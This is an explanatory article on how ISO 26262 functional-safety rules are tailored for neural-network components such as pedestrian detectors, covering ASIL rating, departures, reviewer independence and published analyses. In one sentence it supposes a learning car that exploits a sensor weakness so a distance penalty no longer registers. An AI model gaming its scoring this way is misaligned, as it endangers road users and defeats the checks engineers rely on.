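# How functional-safety standards are adapted to machine learning, and who checks the adaptation

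## What a functional-safety standard requires, and what a learned component is

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. For road vehicles, engineers pursue it mainly through ISO 26262, a twelve-part standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 and replaced with a second edition in 2018. It covers electronics such as those that control braking, steering and airbags, and it suits software that people first specify and then write line by line. Carmakers now also install neural networks, which learn from data to recognise pedestrians, lanes or traffic lights instead of being written line by line. Developers who apply ISO 26262 to such a component omit some safety activities, perform others differently, and record their justification for these changes. The industry calls this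 tailoring, and somebody has to judge whether the justification is sound.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 on safety management, describes the series as an adaptation of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronics, to the needs of road vehicles. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that the Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 involve only the probability of failure. ISO 26262 grades risk with Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. These depend on how severe a hazardous event is, how often the situation arises, and how well the people involved can control it. A driver, for example, can often brake or steer out of trouble. The 2018 edition added trucks, buses and motorcycles, along with guidance on semiconductors, but its list of main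 changes does not include machine learning.

### From a hazard to a test

The standard sets out a series of steps that starts with a description of a vehicle function and ends with tests. One of the fuller public examples is *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The study applies the early phases of ISO 26262 to an ordinary braking system with antilock brakes, traction control and stability control.

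Engineers start with the item definition. The item is the vehicle-level function or system to which they apply the standard, and the definition specifies what the item does, what it connects to and where it ends. Becker and colleagues listed 23 functions, excluded the parking brake from the item, and assumed that the tyres were sound and the driver was fit to drive.

Hazard analysis comes next. The analysts went through each function with seven guidewords, such as "more than intended" and "locked function", and wrote down what each would mean. For the antilock function, "locked function" meant that brake pressure stays in the system after the driver has released the pedal. The analysts identified 171 malfunctions, 159 of which could lead to a hazard for the whole vehicle. They combined these results with those of a second method of analysis and arrived at nine hazards. One was unintended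 deceleration, in which the car slows more, or faster, than the driver or another vehicle system commanded.

Each hazard receives an ASIL, and engineers turn the hazard into a safety goal with the same rating. Here the goal was to prevent unintended deceleration under all operating conditions, at ASIL D. A goal that broad cannot guide a programmer, so the team broke its eight safety goals down into 198 functional safety requirements and assigned them to parts of the system, 91 of them to the electronic control module. Some requirements cover detecting a fault, while others require the system to reach a safe state before the fault can cause harm, for instance by limiting how much braking the electronics can command.

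From there, engineers derive technical requirements, design the hardware and software, and test in reverse order, from small units up to the whole vehicle. People in the industry draw this as a V, with specification and design down the left side and testing up the right. For unintended deceleration, Becker and colleagues proposed a test at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic with the driver braking lightly. The testers inject a fault, such as a false command to the unit that sets brake pressure, and check that the system detects the fault, brakes by the right amount, moves to a safe state and warns the driver. Every test traces back through a requirement and a goal to a hazard recorded at the start.

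### Rating one hazard

Suppose a fault makes a car brake fully on a motorway with traffic close behind. To rate this, engineers choose three classes.

Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. A rear-end collision at that speed is S3. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often a vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs. Motorway driving in traffic is common, so its rating is E4. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. According to *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020), C3 can mean that fewer than 90% of average drivers would avert the harm, and C2 that 90 to 99% would. A driver can do little about a car that brakes fully by itself, and the driver behind has perhaps a second or two to react, so the rating is C3.

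The standard supplies a matrix that converts the three classes into a level. The part for the highest severity is shown below, where QM (quality management) means that the company's ordinary quality process is enough.

| Severity S3 | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

Only the combination of S3, E4 and C3 gives ASIL D. If the exposure is E2 instead, as for a fault that is dangerous only during a rare manoeuvre, the result is ASIL B. When every class is at least 1, the three class numbers can be added to find the level. A sum of 10 (3 + 4 + 3) gives D, 9 gives C, 8 (3 + 2 + 3) gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

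The inputs to this arithmetic are judgements. Two analysts on the braking study could not agree whether unintended acceleration in one motorway scenario was C2 or C3, and a difference of one class changes the rating by one letter. The study rated unintended deceleration D, but guidance from the engineering society SAE, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), gives a range of B to C for excessive braking in light vehicles, as Becker and colleagues report in the bus study. They add that most carmakers keep their ratings private for reasons of competition and liability, so outsiders can seldom check them. Engineers rate a hazard in many driving situations and must keep the strictest result, which limits optimism. A rating of B for unintended braking in one rare situation does not lower the overall rating if the car is also often driven on the motorway, where the rating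 is higher.

### Why the standard prescribes process

Malfunctions have two sorts of cause, and ISO 26262 handles them very differently.

A random hardware fault happens when a physical part wears out or breaks, such as when a wheel-speed sensor develops an internal short. Nobody can predict when a given sensor will fail, but across a million sensors the failures follow a rate that engineers can estimate. They can set numerical targets, add a second sensor, or build in a check that catches the failure in time.

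A systematic fault is a mistake made in the requirements, design, code or manufacturing. Becker and colleagues give the example of a wheel-speed signal with too low a priority on the car's internal network, so that the brake controller acts on old data. Every car with that design has the fault, and the same conditions trigger it each time. A spare copy of the controller does not help, because it contains the same mistake. There is also no table of failure rates to consult, because the mistake was either made or not.

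The standard addresses systematic faults by prescribing how people work. For each stage of development, it provides tables of methods, each marked as highly recommended, recommended or neutral at each ASIL. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, gives everyday examples such as a coding guideline that a tool enforces automatically whenever a programmer submits code, and requirements that engineers can trace from one stage to the next. Developers may substitute other methods if they can give a written rationale for why the departure is acceptable.

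This assurance is indirect, because the D rating describes how rigorously the software was developed. ZVEI acknowledges that software developed to an ASIL can still contain errors. The approach assumes that careful specification, review and testing will leave few dangerous mistakes. That assumption is reasonable for code that people write, because a reviewer can check a line of code against the requirement it implements.

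### A component that nobody wrote

A pedestrian detector, which finds people in camera images so that a car can brake for them, does not fit that arrangement. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023) proposed making automatic emergency braking for pedestrians compulsory on new light vehicles in the United States, and a final rule followed in May 2024. The detector takes an image and returns boxes marking where people seem to be, each with a confidence score. Other software works out whether a person is in the car's path and, if so, requests braking.

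A hand-written detector would need rules for what a person looks like. A rule about upright shapes with two legs fails on a wheelchair user, a child half hidden by a parked van, and anyone in a long coat. Engineers therefore use a neural network, which is essentially a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The formula takes in the image as a grid of brightness values, multiplies and adds these values in successive layers, and outputs boxes and scores.

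At first the weights are random and the boxes are useless. To train the network, people collect a large set of images and draw a box around every pedestrian in them. A training program runs some of the images through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's boxes differ more from the human ones. For every weight, the program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times with different images. When the loss stops falling, the engineers freeze the weights, test the network on labelled images they had held back, and install it in the car.

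People write some parts of a learned component, such as the training program, the layout of the network and the instructions for the people who draw boxes on the images, and a reviewer can read all of these. But whether the car brakes for a particular child depends on the weights, and no single weight stands for "child" or for anything else a requirement might mention. Nobody started with a complete definition of a pedestrian to check the result against, either. The labelled images serve as the specification, and they contain only what somebody happened to collect. If few of them show wheelchair users, errors on wheelchair users add very little to the loss, and training hardly corrects them. Held-back images from the same collection will have the same gap, so the test score can be excellent despite these errors.

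A pedestrian detector can miss a person in the road, so that the car does not brake, or report a person who is not there, so that the car brakes hard for no reason. On a motorway, this unnecessary braking is the event rated S3, E4 and C3. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records which count failures without distinguishing these two errors can lead an assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

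A brake controller that carries out such a request is working correctly, and Becker and colleagues reasonably left mistaken requests from other vehicle systems out of their analysis of the brakes. The detector may have no broken part either, since it computes exactly what its weights specify. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, which is covered by a separate standard, ISO 21448. The error resembles a systematic fault in that every car with the same weights will make the same mistake on the same image. But there may be no faulty line of code for a reviewer to find, and a process designed to keep mistakes out of written code has much less to check.

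### The safety case

Whatever methods developers use, they must combine the results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on something a reader can inspect. For emergency braking, the top claim might be that the function creates no unreasonable risk on public roads below a certain speed. The smaller claims would include that the brakes execute requests correctly and that the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough. Fault-injection tests would support the claim about the brakes. The claim about the detector would need test results and an argument that the test images resemble the roads in question, which is usually the hardest part to support.

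ISO 26262 requires a safety case, and ZVEI advises developers to give it a "clear, understandable and convincing chain of argumentation", since an assessor will not accept verbal assurances. The stated use matters as much as the evidence, because an argument built on daylight images from motorways does not apply to a city street at night.

### What kind of document, and how binding

Committees have written several documents to fill the gap that machine learning leaves in functional-safety standards, and these do not all have the same standing. The table draws on ISO's guide to its publications and, for the voting rule, on the ISO bulletin (2025).

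| Document | Agreement behind it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | At least 75% of the national member bodies that vote, on the draft and again on the final draft | Sets rules or guidelines, with the widest agreement behind them |
| Technical Specification | Not yet enough for an International Standard, or the subject is still developing | Offers specifications for immediate use, while ISO collects feedback |
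| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | Consensus within a working group or an outside organisation, reached quickly to meet an urgent need | Offers specifications for at most six years, after which ISO converts or withdraws it |
| Technical Report | No agreement on requirements, because it contains none | Informs only |

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are International Standards. The document that deals most directly with learned components, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS). It covers trained models in series-production vehicles and concentrates on machine learning. ISO published it in December 2024 and already lists it for revision. It presents the considered view of a group of specialists, which is valuable, but it has not been through the vote that ISO 26262 had to pass.

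All four kinds of document are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ZVEI pointed out in 2020 that ISO 26262 was neither an EU nor a UN regulation, and that a carmaker could get a new model approved without it. In practice, suppliers have little choice, because most contracts for automotive electronics explicitly require compliance. Product liability law also gives manufacturers a reason to comply. A manufacturer whose car injures someone may have to show that it worked to the state of the art, and the industry usually treats full compliance with ISO 26262 as the minimum for that. ZVEI concedes that only a judge can decide whether the standard was necessary in a given case, but it advises manufacturers to assume that it was.

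## How ISO 26262 permits departures and who must review them

A developer who claims to comply with ISO 26262 must meet each requirement unless one of two exceptions applies (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018, part on safety management, clause 4.2). Either the developer has tailored the safety activities in a way that shows the requirement does not apply, or a rationale explains why the non-compliance is acceptable and somebody has evaluated that rationale as the standard prescribes.

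A company that makes only software can use the tailoring exception for requirements on evaluating hardware. A team that has not met a requirement that plainly applies to its component needs the rationale. Engineers tend to call both tailoring. ISO's marked-up comparison of the editions shows that the 2011 edition required the rationale to be "assessed", which the 2018 edition changed to "evaluated". The new word probably makes it clearer that a review can be enough, without a full functional safety assessment.

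### Replacing a listed method

Clause 4.3 covers the tables of methods, where most departures in software begin. Some entries have plain numbers (1, 2, 3), and by default a developer must apply all of those that the table marks as recommended or highly recommended for the relevant ASIL. Other entries have a number and a letter (1a, 1b, 1c). The developer chooses an appropriate combination of these, preferring the more strongly recommended ones, and gives a rationale for the choice.

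In both cases the developer may use a method that is not in the table. For the plainly numbered entries, the 2011 edition required developers to apply all methods as recommended and to give a rationale if they used others. The 2018 edition expressly allows them to replace even a highly recommended method, provided they explain why the substitute complies with the requirement behind the table. In its guidance on the first edition, ISO (2012) explained this flexibility by comparing ISO 26262 with its parent standard, IEC 61508. IEC 61508 prescribes specific methods and requires a detailed rationale for any alternative, whereas ISO 26262 attaches a goal to each set of methods and lets the developer reach it another way.

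Clause 4.3 lets a developer replace one method with another, but the developer must still meet the requirement that the method serves. A developer who wants to drop the requirement itself has to use clause 4.2.

### The nine tailoring requirements

Clause 6.4.5 contains nine requirements for tailoring in a particular project. Applied FuSa's *Tailoring of Safety Activities* (2026), a podcast episode for functional-safety practitioners, correctly concludes that most of them only point to rules elsewhere in the standard. But several of those rules are demanding.

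The developer must record all tailoring in the safety plan, which sets out who will do which safety work and when, and must explain why the tailored work is still sufficient to achieve functional safety. According to *What is Tailoring in Functional Safety?*, an explainer from the engineering consultancy LHP, this rationale must take account of the ASILs involved and be reviewed either with the safety plan or during the functional safety assessment. A company can also tailor for all its projects at once, but only by splitting, combining, repeating or reordering phases of work, or by omitting a phase with a rationale that the phase does not apply.

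The next requirement covers changes to existing products. Engineers carry out an impact analysis to identify what a change affects, and they repeat only the affected safety work. The tailoring must match the analysis, and they must identify and rework the affected documents.

ISO 26262 lets a developer skip some of the work on a component by arguing that it is proven in use, meaning that an identical or nearly identical component has already served in the field without trouble. At ASIL D, Part 8 of the standard requires the developer to show with 70% confidence that fewer than one incident occurs per billion hours of operation, where an incident is a reported failure that could violate a safety goal. If incidents happen at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). For 70% confidence this probability can be at most 0.3, so *t* must be at least −ln(0.3)/λ,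 which is about 1.2 billion incident-free hours when λ is one per billion hours. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would take four years to accumulate that. ASIL A requires a hundredth as many hours.

A carmaker that retrains its pedestrian detector every few months would struggle to use this argument. The detector behaves a little differently with each new set of weights, so the carmaker must show that hours driven with the old weights count as evidence for the new ones. Drivers also seldom report that the car missed a pedestrian if they saw the pedestrian in time themselves.

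**Tools, software components and hardware.** Three further requirements refer the developer to other clauses of Part 8. According to ZVEI, engineers assess a software tool by asking whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or fail to reveal one, and how likely they are to notice. The answers determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. A program that generates code from a model gets level 3 if nobody checks its output, and the developer must then qualify the tool, for example by testing it or by showing that its maker followed a safety standard. If the team fully verifies the generated code, the same program gets level 1 and needs no qualification. For existing software components and hardware elements, the developer can similarly test and document the finished part instead of reconstructing its development history.

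Suppliers often develop a chip or a piece of software before they know which car it will go into. The standard calls such a product a safety element out of context. Since there is no vehicle system yet to analyse for hazards, the supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and an ASIL, develops the element to meet them, and records all the assumptions in a safety manual. The carmaker must later check that the assumed requirements match the real ones and that the car satisfies the conditions in the manual. If the requirements do not match, the carmaker adds safety measures or finds another element.

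Suppose a supplier develops a pedestrian detector on the assumption that the camera sits 1.3 metres above the road, and a van maker mounts it at 2.2 metres. The supplier's safety case no longer covers this vehicle, even if it has no flaws. ZVEI warns that users of elements developed on such assumptions easily overlook the work they are responsible for.

The last two requirements concern connecting to systems outside the standard, such as equipment that another company mounts on a truck, and integrating safety-related systems developed to different rules. Trucks and buses were out of scope only in the first edition, which covered passenger cars up to 3,500 kg, although Applied FuSa describes them as generally out of scope.

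The records can be brief. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project, develops a shared software platform for vehicles as an element out of context. Its published safety plan, *Safety management*, lists 28 documents that ISO 26262 requires but the project will not produce, and groups them under eight reasons of a sentence or two each. Eleven of the documents are the responsibility of whoever integrates the platform into a car, and three others concern hardware, which the project does not make. These reasons are easy to accept. The project also omits five documents on dividing work between companies, because it regards all contributors as members of one team. This is a judgement that may be fair for an open-source project, but a reviewer could reasonably ask who is responsible for a contributor's mistake.

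ISO is working on a third edition of ISO 26262. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 opened on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope still lists proven-in-use arguments, software tools, component qualification and hardware evaluation, but has no separate entry for machine-learned components. ISO is also preparing a new draft of Part 2, which contains the tailoring rules.

### Who reviews the work

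ISO's guidance distinguishes verification from confirmation measures. Verification checks whether a piece of work is complete and correct, for instance whether the software meets its specification. The three confirmation measures check whether the developers chose, tailored and carried out the safety activities properly, and whether the item achieves functional safety.

In a confirmation review, a reviewer checks one important document, such as the safety plan or the safety case, against the standard's requirements. Since 2018, the reviewer has had to check whether the content is correct, complete, consistent and adequate, according to 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a translated article from a Chinese automotive site.

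A functional safety audit examines the process. The auditor asks whether the team did what the safety plan committed it to.

The functional safety assessment is the broadest of the three. The assessor uses the results of the reviews and audits, considers whether the safety measures are appropriate and effective, and recommends accepting, conditionally accepting or rejecting the item's functional safety. Planning should start no later than system-level development, and the assessor must finish before the company releases the product for production. After a rejection or conditional acceptance, the assessor evaluates the corrections.

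The standard also specifies how far removed the checker must be from the people whose work is under review:

- **I0:** the company should carry out the measure, and if it does, the checker must be someone other than the author.
- **I1:** the company must carry it out, with a checker other than the author.
- **I2:** the checker must also come from outside the team and report to a different direct superior.
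- **I3:** the checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

The required level depends on the measure and on the highest ASIL among the item's safety goals. For three of the measures, the 2018 edition sets these levels:

| Confirmation measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
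| Review of the safety plan | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | No requirement | I0 | I2 | I3 |

The hazard analysis needs the most independent reviewer at every ASIL because its result determines the ASIL. A team that rated its own hazards too leniently would also reduce the scrutiny of everything that followed.

None of these levels requires a checker from outside the company. I3 concerns independence from the department, and 42HOW describes the checker as somebody from a different department or organisation. A carmaker with a central safety office can meet I3 with its own employees, provided the office has its own management and budget and the development department has no say over its verdict. The vehicle manufacturer also appoints the people who carry out the full assessment. Many companies hire outside certifiers, but ISO 26262 does not require this. There is also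 no established scheme for qualifying assessors. ZVEI wrote in 2020 that the industry relies on their experience and reputation.

An assessment at a supplier covers only the part the supplier makes, at the highest ASIL that part inherits, so a supplier may receive less scrutiny than the vehicle function as a whole. ISO's guidance gives the example of a function with one safety goal at ASIL D and another at ASIL A. A supplier that works only on elements for the ASIL A goal needs no functional safety assessment on its own premises, even though the whole function needs one.

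### One departure from start to finish

Suppose a carmaker's own team is building the pedestrian detector for an emergency braking system. Unnecessary braking on a motorway has an ASIL of D, and the detector inherits this rating. (Developers can sometimes split an ASIL between elements, but assume that this team has not.)

The team has to test software units, the smallest separately testable pieces of the program, and measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. This measure is called structural coverage. One form of it, branch coverage, is the percentage of "if" decisions that the tests have sent both ways. If coverage is too low, the team has to add tests or provide a rationale, because code that has never run under test could do something nobody intended.

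Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. The software that runs the network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one photograph of an empty car park can exercise almost every line of code. The team therefore decides to replace code coverage with dataset coverage, which measures how well the test images represent the conditions the car will meet.

The team chooses five factors: three kinds of light, three kinds of weather, three distances, four types of pedestrian (adult on foot, child, wheelchair user, cyclist pushing a bicycle), and whether something partly hides the person. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 216 combinations. Collecting images for all of them is expensive, so the team requires only that every pair of values from different factors appear together, such as each kind of light with each type of pedestrian. There are 89 such pairs. The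 test set covers all of them, and the team reports 100% coverage.

The team needs to state in the safety plan that it will measure dataset coverage for the network instead of structural coverage. It also needs to give a rationale, which should explain why structural coverage is uninformative here, why these five factors are the right ones, and why covering pairs is enough at ASIL D. The test specification describes the measure in detail, the test report gives the result, and the safety case cites both as evidence.

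Measuring only dataset coverage would be hard to defend as a simple change of method under clause 4.3. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a paper that rewrites the software requirements of ISO 26262 for trained models, distinguishes dataset coverage, which concerns the inputs, from structural coverage, which concerns the implementation. Its adapted version of the requirement still calls for structural coverage, and the paper points to measures designed for neural networks, such as neuron coverage, roughly the share of the network's units that the tests have activated. If these measures reveal gaps, the team adds test images, which must also satisfy the dataset requirements. A team that measures only dataset coverage has not met the structural coverage requirement, so it needs one of the exceptions in clause 4.2.

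A colleague verifies the test specification and the results. Someone with I3 independence reviews the safety plan, including the new entry. An auditor, also at I3, checks that the team carried out the substitute activity. The assessor, again at I3, decides whether the argument as a whole is sound.

The reviewer can send back the plan if the rationale is missing, or if it explains why the old measure is useless but not why the new one is good enough. A more careful reviewer would also ask about the unintended behaviour that structural coverage is supposed to expose, since well-chosen images do not show what else the network has learned. The reviewer could also challenge the 100% pair coverage, because twelve well-chosen combinations can cover all 89 pairs. The test set could therefore omit the other 204 combinations, including a partly hidden wheelchair user in the rain at night. The assessor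 can reject the item's functional safety on any of these grounds, or accept it on condition that the team collects more images.

ISO 26262 contains no figure for sufficient dataset coverage, so the reviewer has nothing to compare the team's target with. The standard requires people to be competent for their responsibilities, but it does not specifically require the reviewer to know anything about machine learning. Nobody has to open the image files, check a sample of the labels or rerun the test, although a careful assessor might. The company does not have to show the rationale to anyone outside it.

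ISO 26262 expressly excludes from its scope nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is faulty. A reviewer who applies only this standard can therefore accept the coverage argument without deciding whether the detector finds enough pedestrians.

The requirements would be even looser at ASIL B. Someone other than the author would have to review the safety plan, but this could be a teammate who reports to the same manager. The company could omit the assessment.

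### Is nothing compulsory?

Applied FuSa sums up the requirements of ISO 26262 as "everything goes, nothing's a must", which is close to true of the method tables. No method in them is indispensable, and an engineer who insists on one only because the standard lists it has misread clause 4.3.

The motto is wrong as a description of the whole standard, and the podcast's own account is stricter. The presenter says that the team must document and justify every deviation, and that reviewers or assessors will examine it. Under clause 4.2, the developer must meet a requirement unless somebody shows why it need not be met, so the burden of proof always lies with whoever wants to depart from it. Some tailoring routes also have strict conditions. For example, 100 million trouble-free hours are not enough for a proven-in-use argument at ASIL D, however well written the rationale is.

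The podcast also raises, but does not answer, the question of whether a developer could tailor the requirements on tailoring. Read literally, clause 4.2 applies to every requirement, including those on review. But a rationale for non-compliance counts only after someone has evaluated it in accordance with the standard, so a company would need a reviewer's agreement to omit review.

The motto is most misleading when applied to old documents. According to the podcast, when a change affects safety documentation that does not comply with ISO 26262, the developer must identify the activities needed to make it comply. The presenter then advises teams to ask first whether the non-compliance creates an unacceptable risk and, if it does not, to leave the document alone and record why. Clause 4.2 can permit this, but only after someone has evaluated the reason, so writing an explanation in the safety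 plan is not enough.

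## Which ISO 26262 requirements fail for machine learning

ISO 26262 has no rules specifically for machine learning, so a team that trains a network must work out which requirements the network can meet and which will need a rationale. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, advises against using artificial intelligence in most safety software.

### The advice in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Part 3 of the 2010 edition lists software techniques and how strongly it recommends each one at each level. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, reports that AI is listed as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. According to the post, one of the main objections is that AI is too complex.

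A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended", but should give the reason in the safety planning and agree it with the assessor. The AI entry, in the table on software architecture, covers only fault correction, and the description in Part 7 says that AI can efficiently support supervisory actions. The committee probably had in mind programs that diagnose faults in other equipment, not neural networks that detect pedestrians.

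The Analog Devices engineer found no mention of AI in ISO 26262 and reasoned that carmakers should, in theory, fall back on IEC 61508. The engineer noted in the same post that AI already seemed widespread in new automotive technology, so carmakers evidently did not treat the advice as binding.

The 2010 edition is still the published one, but voting on the final text of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) lists a clarification on AI among the main changes. The draft scope that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment divides AI into technology classes. Roughly, existing functional-safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs further methods that engineers can identify, and class III needs methods that nobody can yet identify. The draft covers class II only in combination with a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, one part of which was still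 a committee draft in April 2026. A deep network for detecting pedestrians would hardly qualify as class I. The draft of Part 3 that IEC (2025) circulated keeps the table on software architecture, but its contents list gives only table titles, so it doesn't show whether the entry on AI remains.

### Five areas of conflict

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) finds five places in the standard's first edition where a trained component needs different treatment from other software. All five are in hazard analysis or software development.

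The definition of a hazard in ISO 26262 is one part that fails for machine learning, because it covers only harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Drivers who trust a steering assistant too much may stop watching the road and crash although nothing has malfunctioned, so "An Analysis of ISO 26262: Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software" recommends a broader definition. According to the paper, the existing rules already cover some unusual failures. For example, a car that learns by trial and error, and loses points for driving too close to others, might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers the distance. The existing rules apply because this behaviour comes from a fault in the scoring.

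Networks can also have their own kinds of faults, in their layout, learning algorithm or training data, and the authors would require tools designed to find them. These faults still lead to a wrong output for some input, as in most software, so the authors see no need for a new kind of failure analysis.

A third conflict is that developers use training data in place of a specification. A fourth arises when one network does everything from camera image to steering command. Under ISO 26262, software should consist of small units, each with a clear purpose, and such a network has no such units. Retraining can change any structure that engineers find inside it. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard allow machine learning only in individual components.

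The last conflict concerns the tables of methods. Part 6, on software, lists 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual units. The authors sorted these 34 into three groups:

- Some work unchanged, such as tests at the boundaries of the input range. So does fault injection, since a tester can break links in a network or change its weights at random.
- Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which people go through an implementation step by step.
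- The rest concern code and have no counterpart in a network. An example is the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

About 40% of the unit techniques, or roughly 14, fell into the last group. The share was similar among the highly recommended techniques alone. The results for each ASIL show that most of the highly recommended techniques that work unchanged apply at the lower ASILs, so developers of an ASIL D function get the least help from the standard.

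The 40% figure is easy to misread because every technique has equal weight in it. Losing a rule about variable names does little damage by itself. Walk-throughs matter much more, but they are classed as only needing adaptation, even though nobody had an established way to adapt them.

### Rewriting Part 6

Salay and Czarnecki produced a better measure in 2018, when they rewrote the software requirements for networks that learn from labelled examples. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* counts 83 methods, apparently because it adds eight coding guidelines to the earlier 75. They gave each method a weight of 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if the standard recommends it. They calculated how much of the total weight remains usable if developers lack either a specification or an interpretable implementation. Verification here means checking the design and implementation,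 for example by inspection, and testing means running the software.

| Situation | Verification still usable | Testing still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

These figures are averages over the four ASILs and vary very little between them. A pedestrian detector lacks both a complete specification and interpretable weights, and the paper gives no score for that combination. The detector's score can be no higher than the lower figure in each column, so at most about a quarter of the verification and half of the testing remain.

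The paper adapts existing requirements where possible and adds new ones to fill gaps. One new requirement, MLIN1, allows machine learning only if ordinary programming could not do the job acceptably. For example, "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs machine learning because nobody can list everything that makes something a pedestrian, whereas engineers can specify "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and implement it with radar or laser sensors. The obstacle requirement is also stricter, since every pedestrian is an obstacle, and the paper treats it as sufficient for avoiding pedestrians. But a car that brakes hard for every obstacle will also brake for a cardboard box on the motorway, where unnecessary braking can be an ASIL D hazard.

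Another requirement, MLDS2, requires developers to check the data set against a written specification of what it should contain. MLTE1 requires them to analyse why the network passed or failed each test. A detector might rely on zebra crossings to find people because most of the people in its images stand on them. It would then pass its tests but miss someone crossing elsewhere.

### A complete specification

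Part 6 assumes that developers fully specify what each unit must do to be safe. A complete specification covers every possible input, including those nobody tests, and gives reviewers something to compare the implementation with.

Training data cannot do this, because it covers only the examples it contains. Training does not count as verification either, because good agreement with the examples is evidence only that the network was fitted to them successfully, not that it will behave safely on other images.

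Salay and Czarnecki propose two partial substitutes. One is a specification of the data. The other is the strongest partial specification that developers can write, meaning rules that must hold for every input but do not fully determine the output. For example, anything more than 8 feet tall is very probably not a pedestrian. Other rules specify which changes to an image should not change the output. If *F* is the detector and *g* shifts an image *I* slightly to the right, then *F*(*g*(*I*)) should equal *F*(*I*) for every image. Developers can use such rules to generate training images, to check the finished network, or to monitor its output on the road.

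The authors recognise that the rules have limits. A rule that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian still requires someone to specify what a leg is. Rules about changes also need boundaries. A detector should ignore light snow, but enough snow will hide a person completely, so someone has to decide how much snow the rule covers.

Errors on known inputs are also hard to eliminate in machine learning. Part 6 calls for tests to show that a unit does what its developers specified, so every failed test is serious at every ASIL. Programmers can usually correct the code until the known failures are gone. A detector that finds 99% of the 10,000 people in a test set still misses 100, and retraining it to find those may cause it to miss others. ISO 26262 allows a small failure rate in hardware but not in software. The 2018 paper proposes basing the acceptable error rate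 on the safety requirements and their ASIL, but it doesn't give a number for each level.

### Tracing a requirement to the code

Traceability links each safety requirement to the hazard behind it and to the code that implements it. Engineers can use these links to find requirements that no code implements, and code that no requirement calls for and that may do something nobody intended. When a test fails, the links also help them find what to change and retest.

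In a neural network, a requirement can be traced only as far as the weights, and the same weights contribute to detecting both a child and a cyclist. Engineers correct an error by changing the data or the training, which can change every weight. Salay and colleagues point out that even training again on the same data can produce a network with very different weights but similar behavior. This makes it hard to find the cause of an error or to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

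Developers can instead trace requirements through the data. They link the hazard to a requirement such as "identify pedestrians", that requirement to a specification of the images, and the specification to the images and the test results. An assessor can then confirm, for example, that the team collected 5,000 images of wheelchair users because a requirement called for them. The assessor can confirm that the network learned to recognise them only by testing it.

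### Code coverage on a toy network

The purpose of structural coverage is to expose untested code that may do something unintended. A toy network shows why it fails. Suppose the network receives the height *h* and width *w* of a shape in metres, and calculates:

- *a* = max(0, *h* − *w*)
- *b* = max(0, *h* − 2)
- score = *a* − 3*b* − 0.5

The network reports a person if the score is above zero. Its two hidden units are *a* and *b*, and the constants stand for the weights that training would have set. The team tests it on an adult, a car and a lorry.

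| Shape | *h* | *w* | *a* | *b* | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (tested) | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.8 | Person |
| Car (tested) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | No person |
| Lorry (tested) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −3.0 | No person |
| Wheelchair user from the side (not tested) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | No person |
| Bollard (not tested) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | Person |

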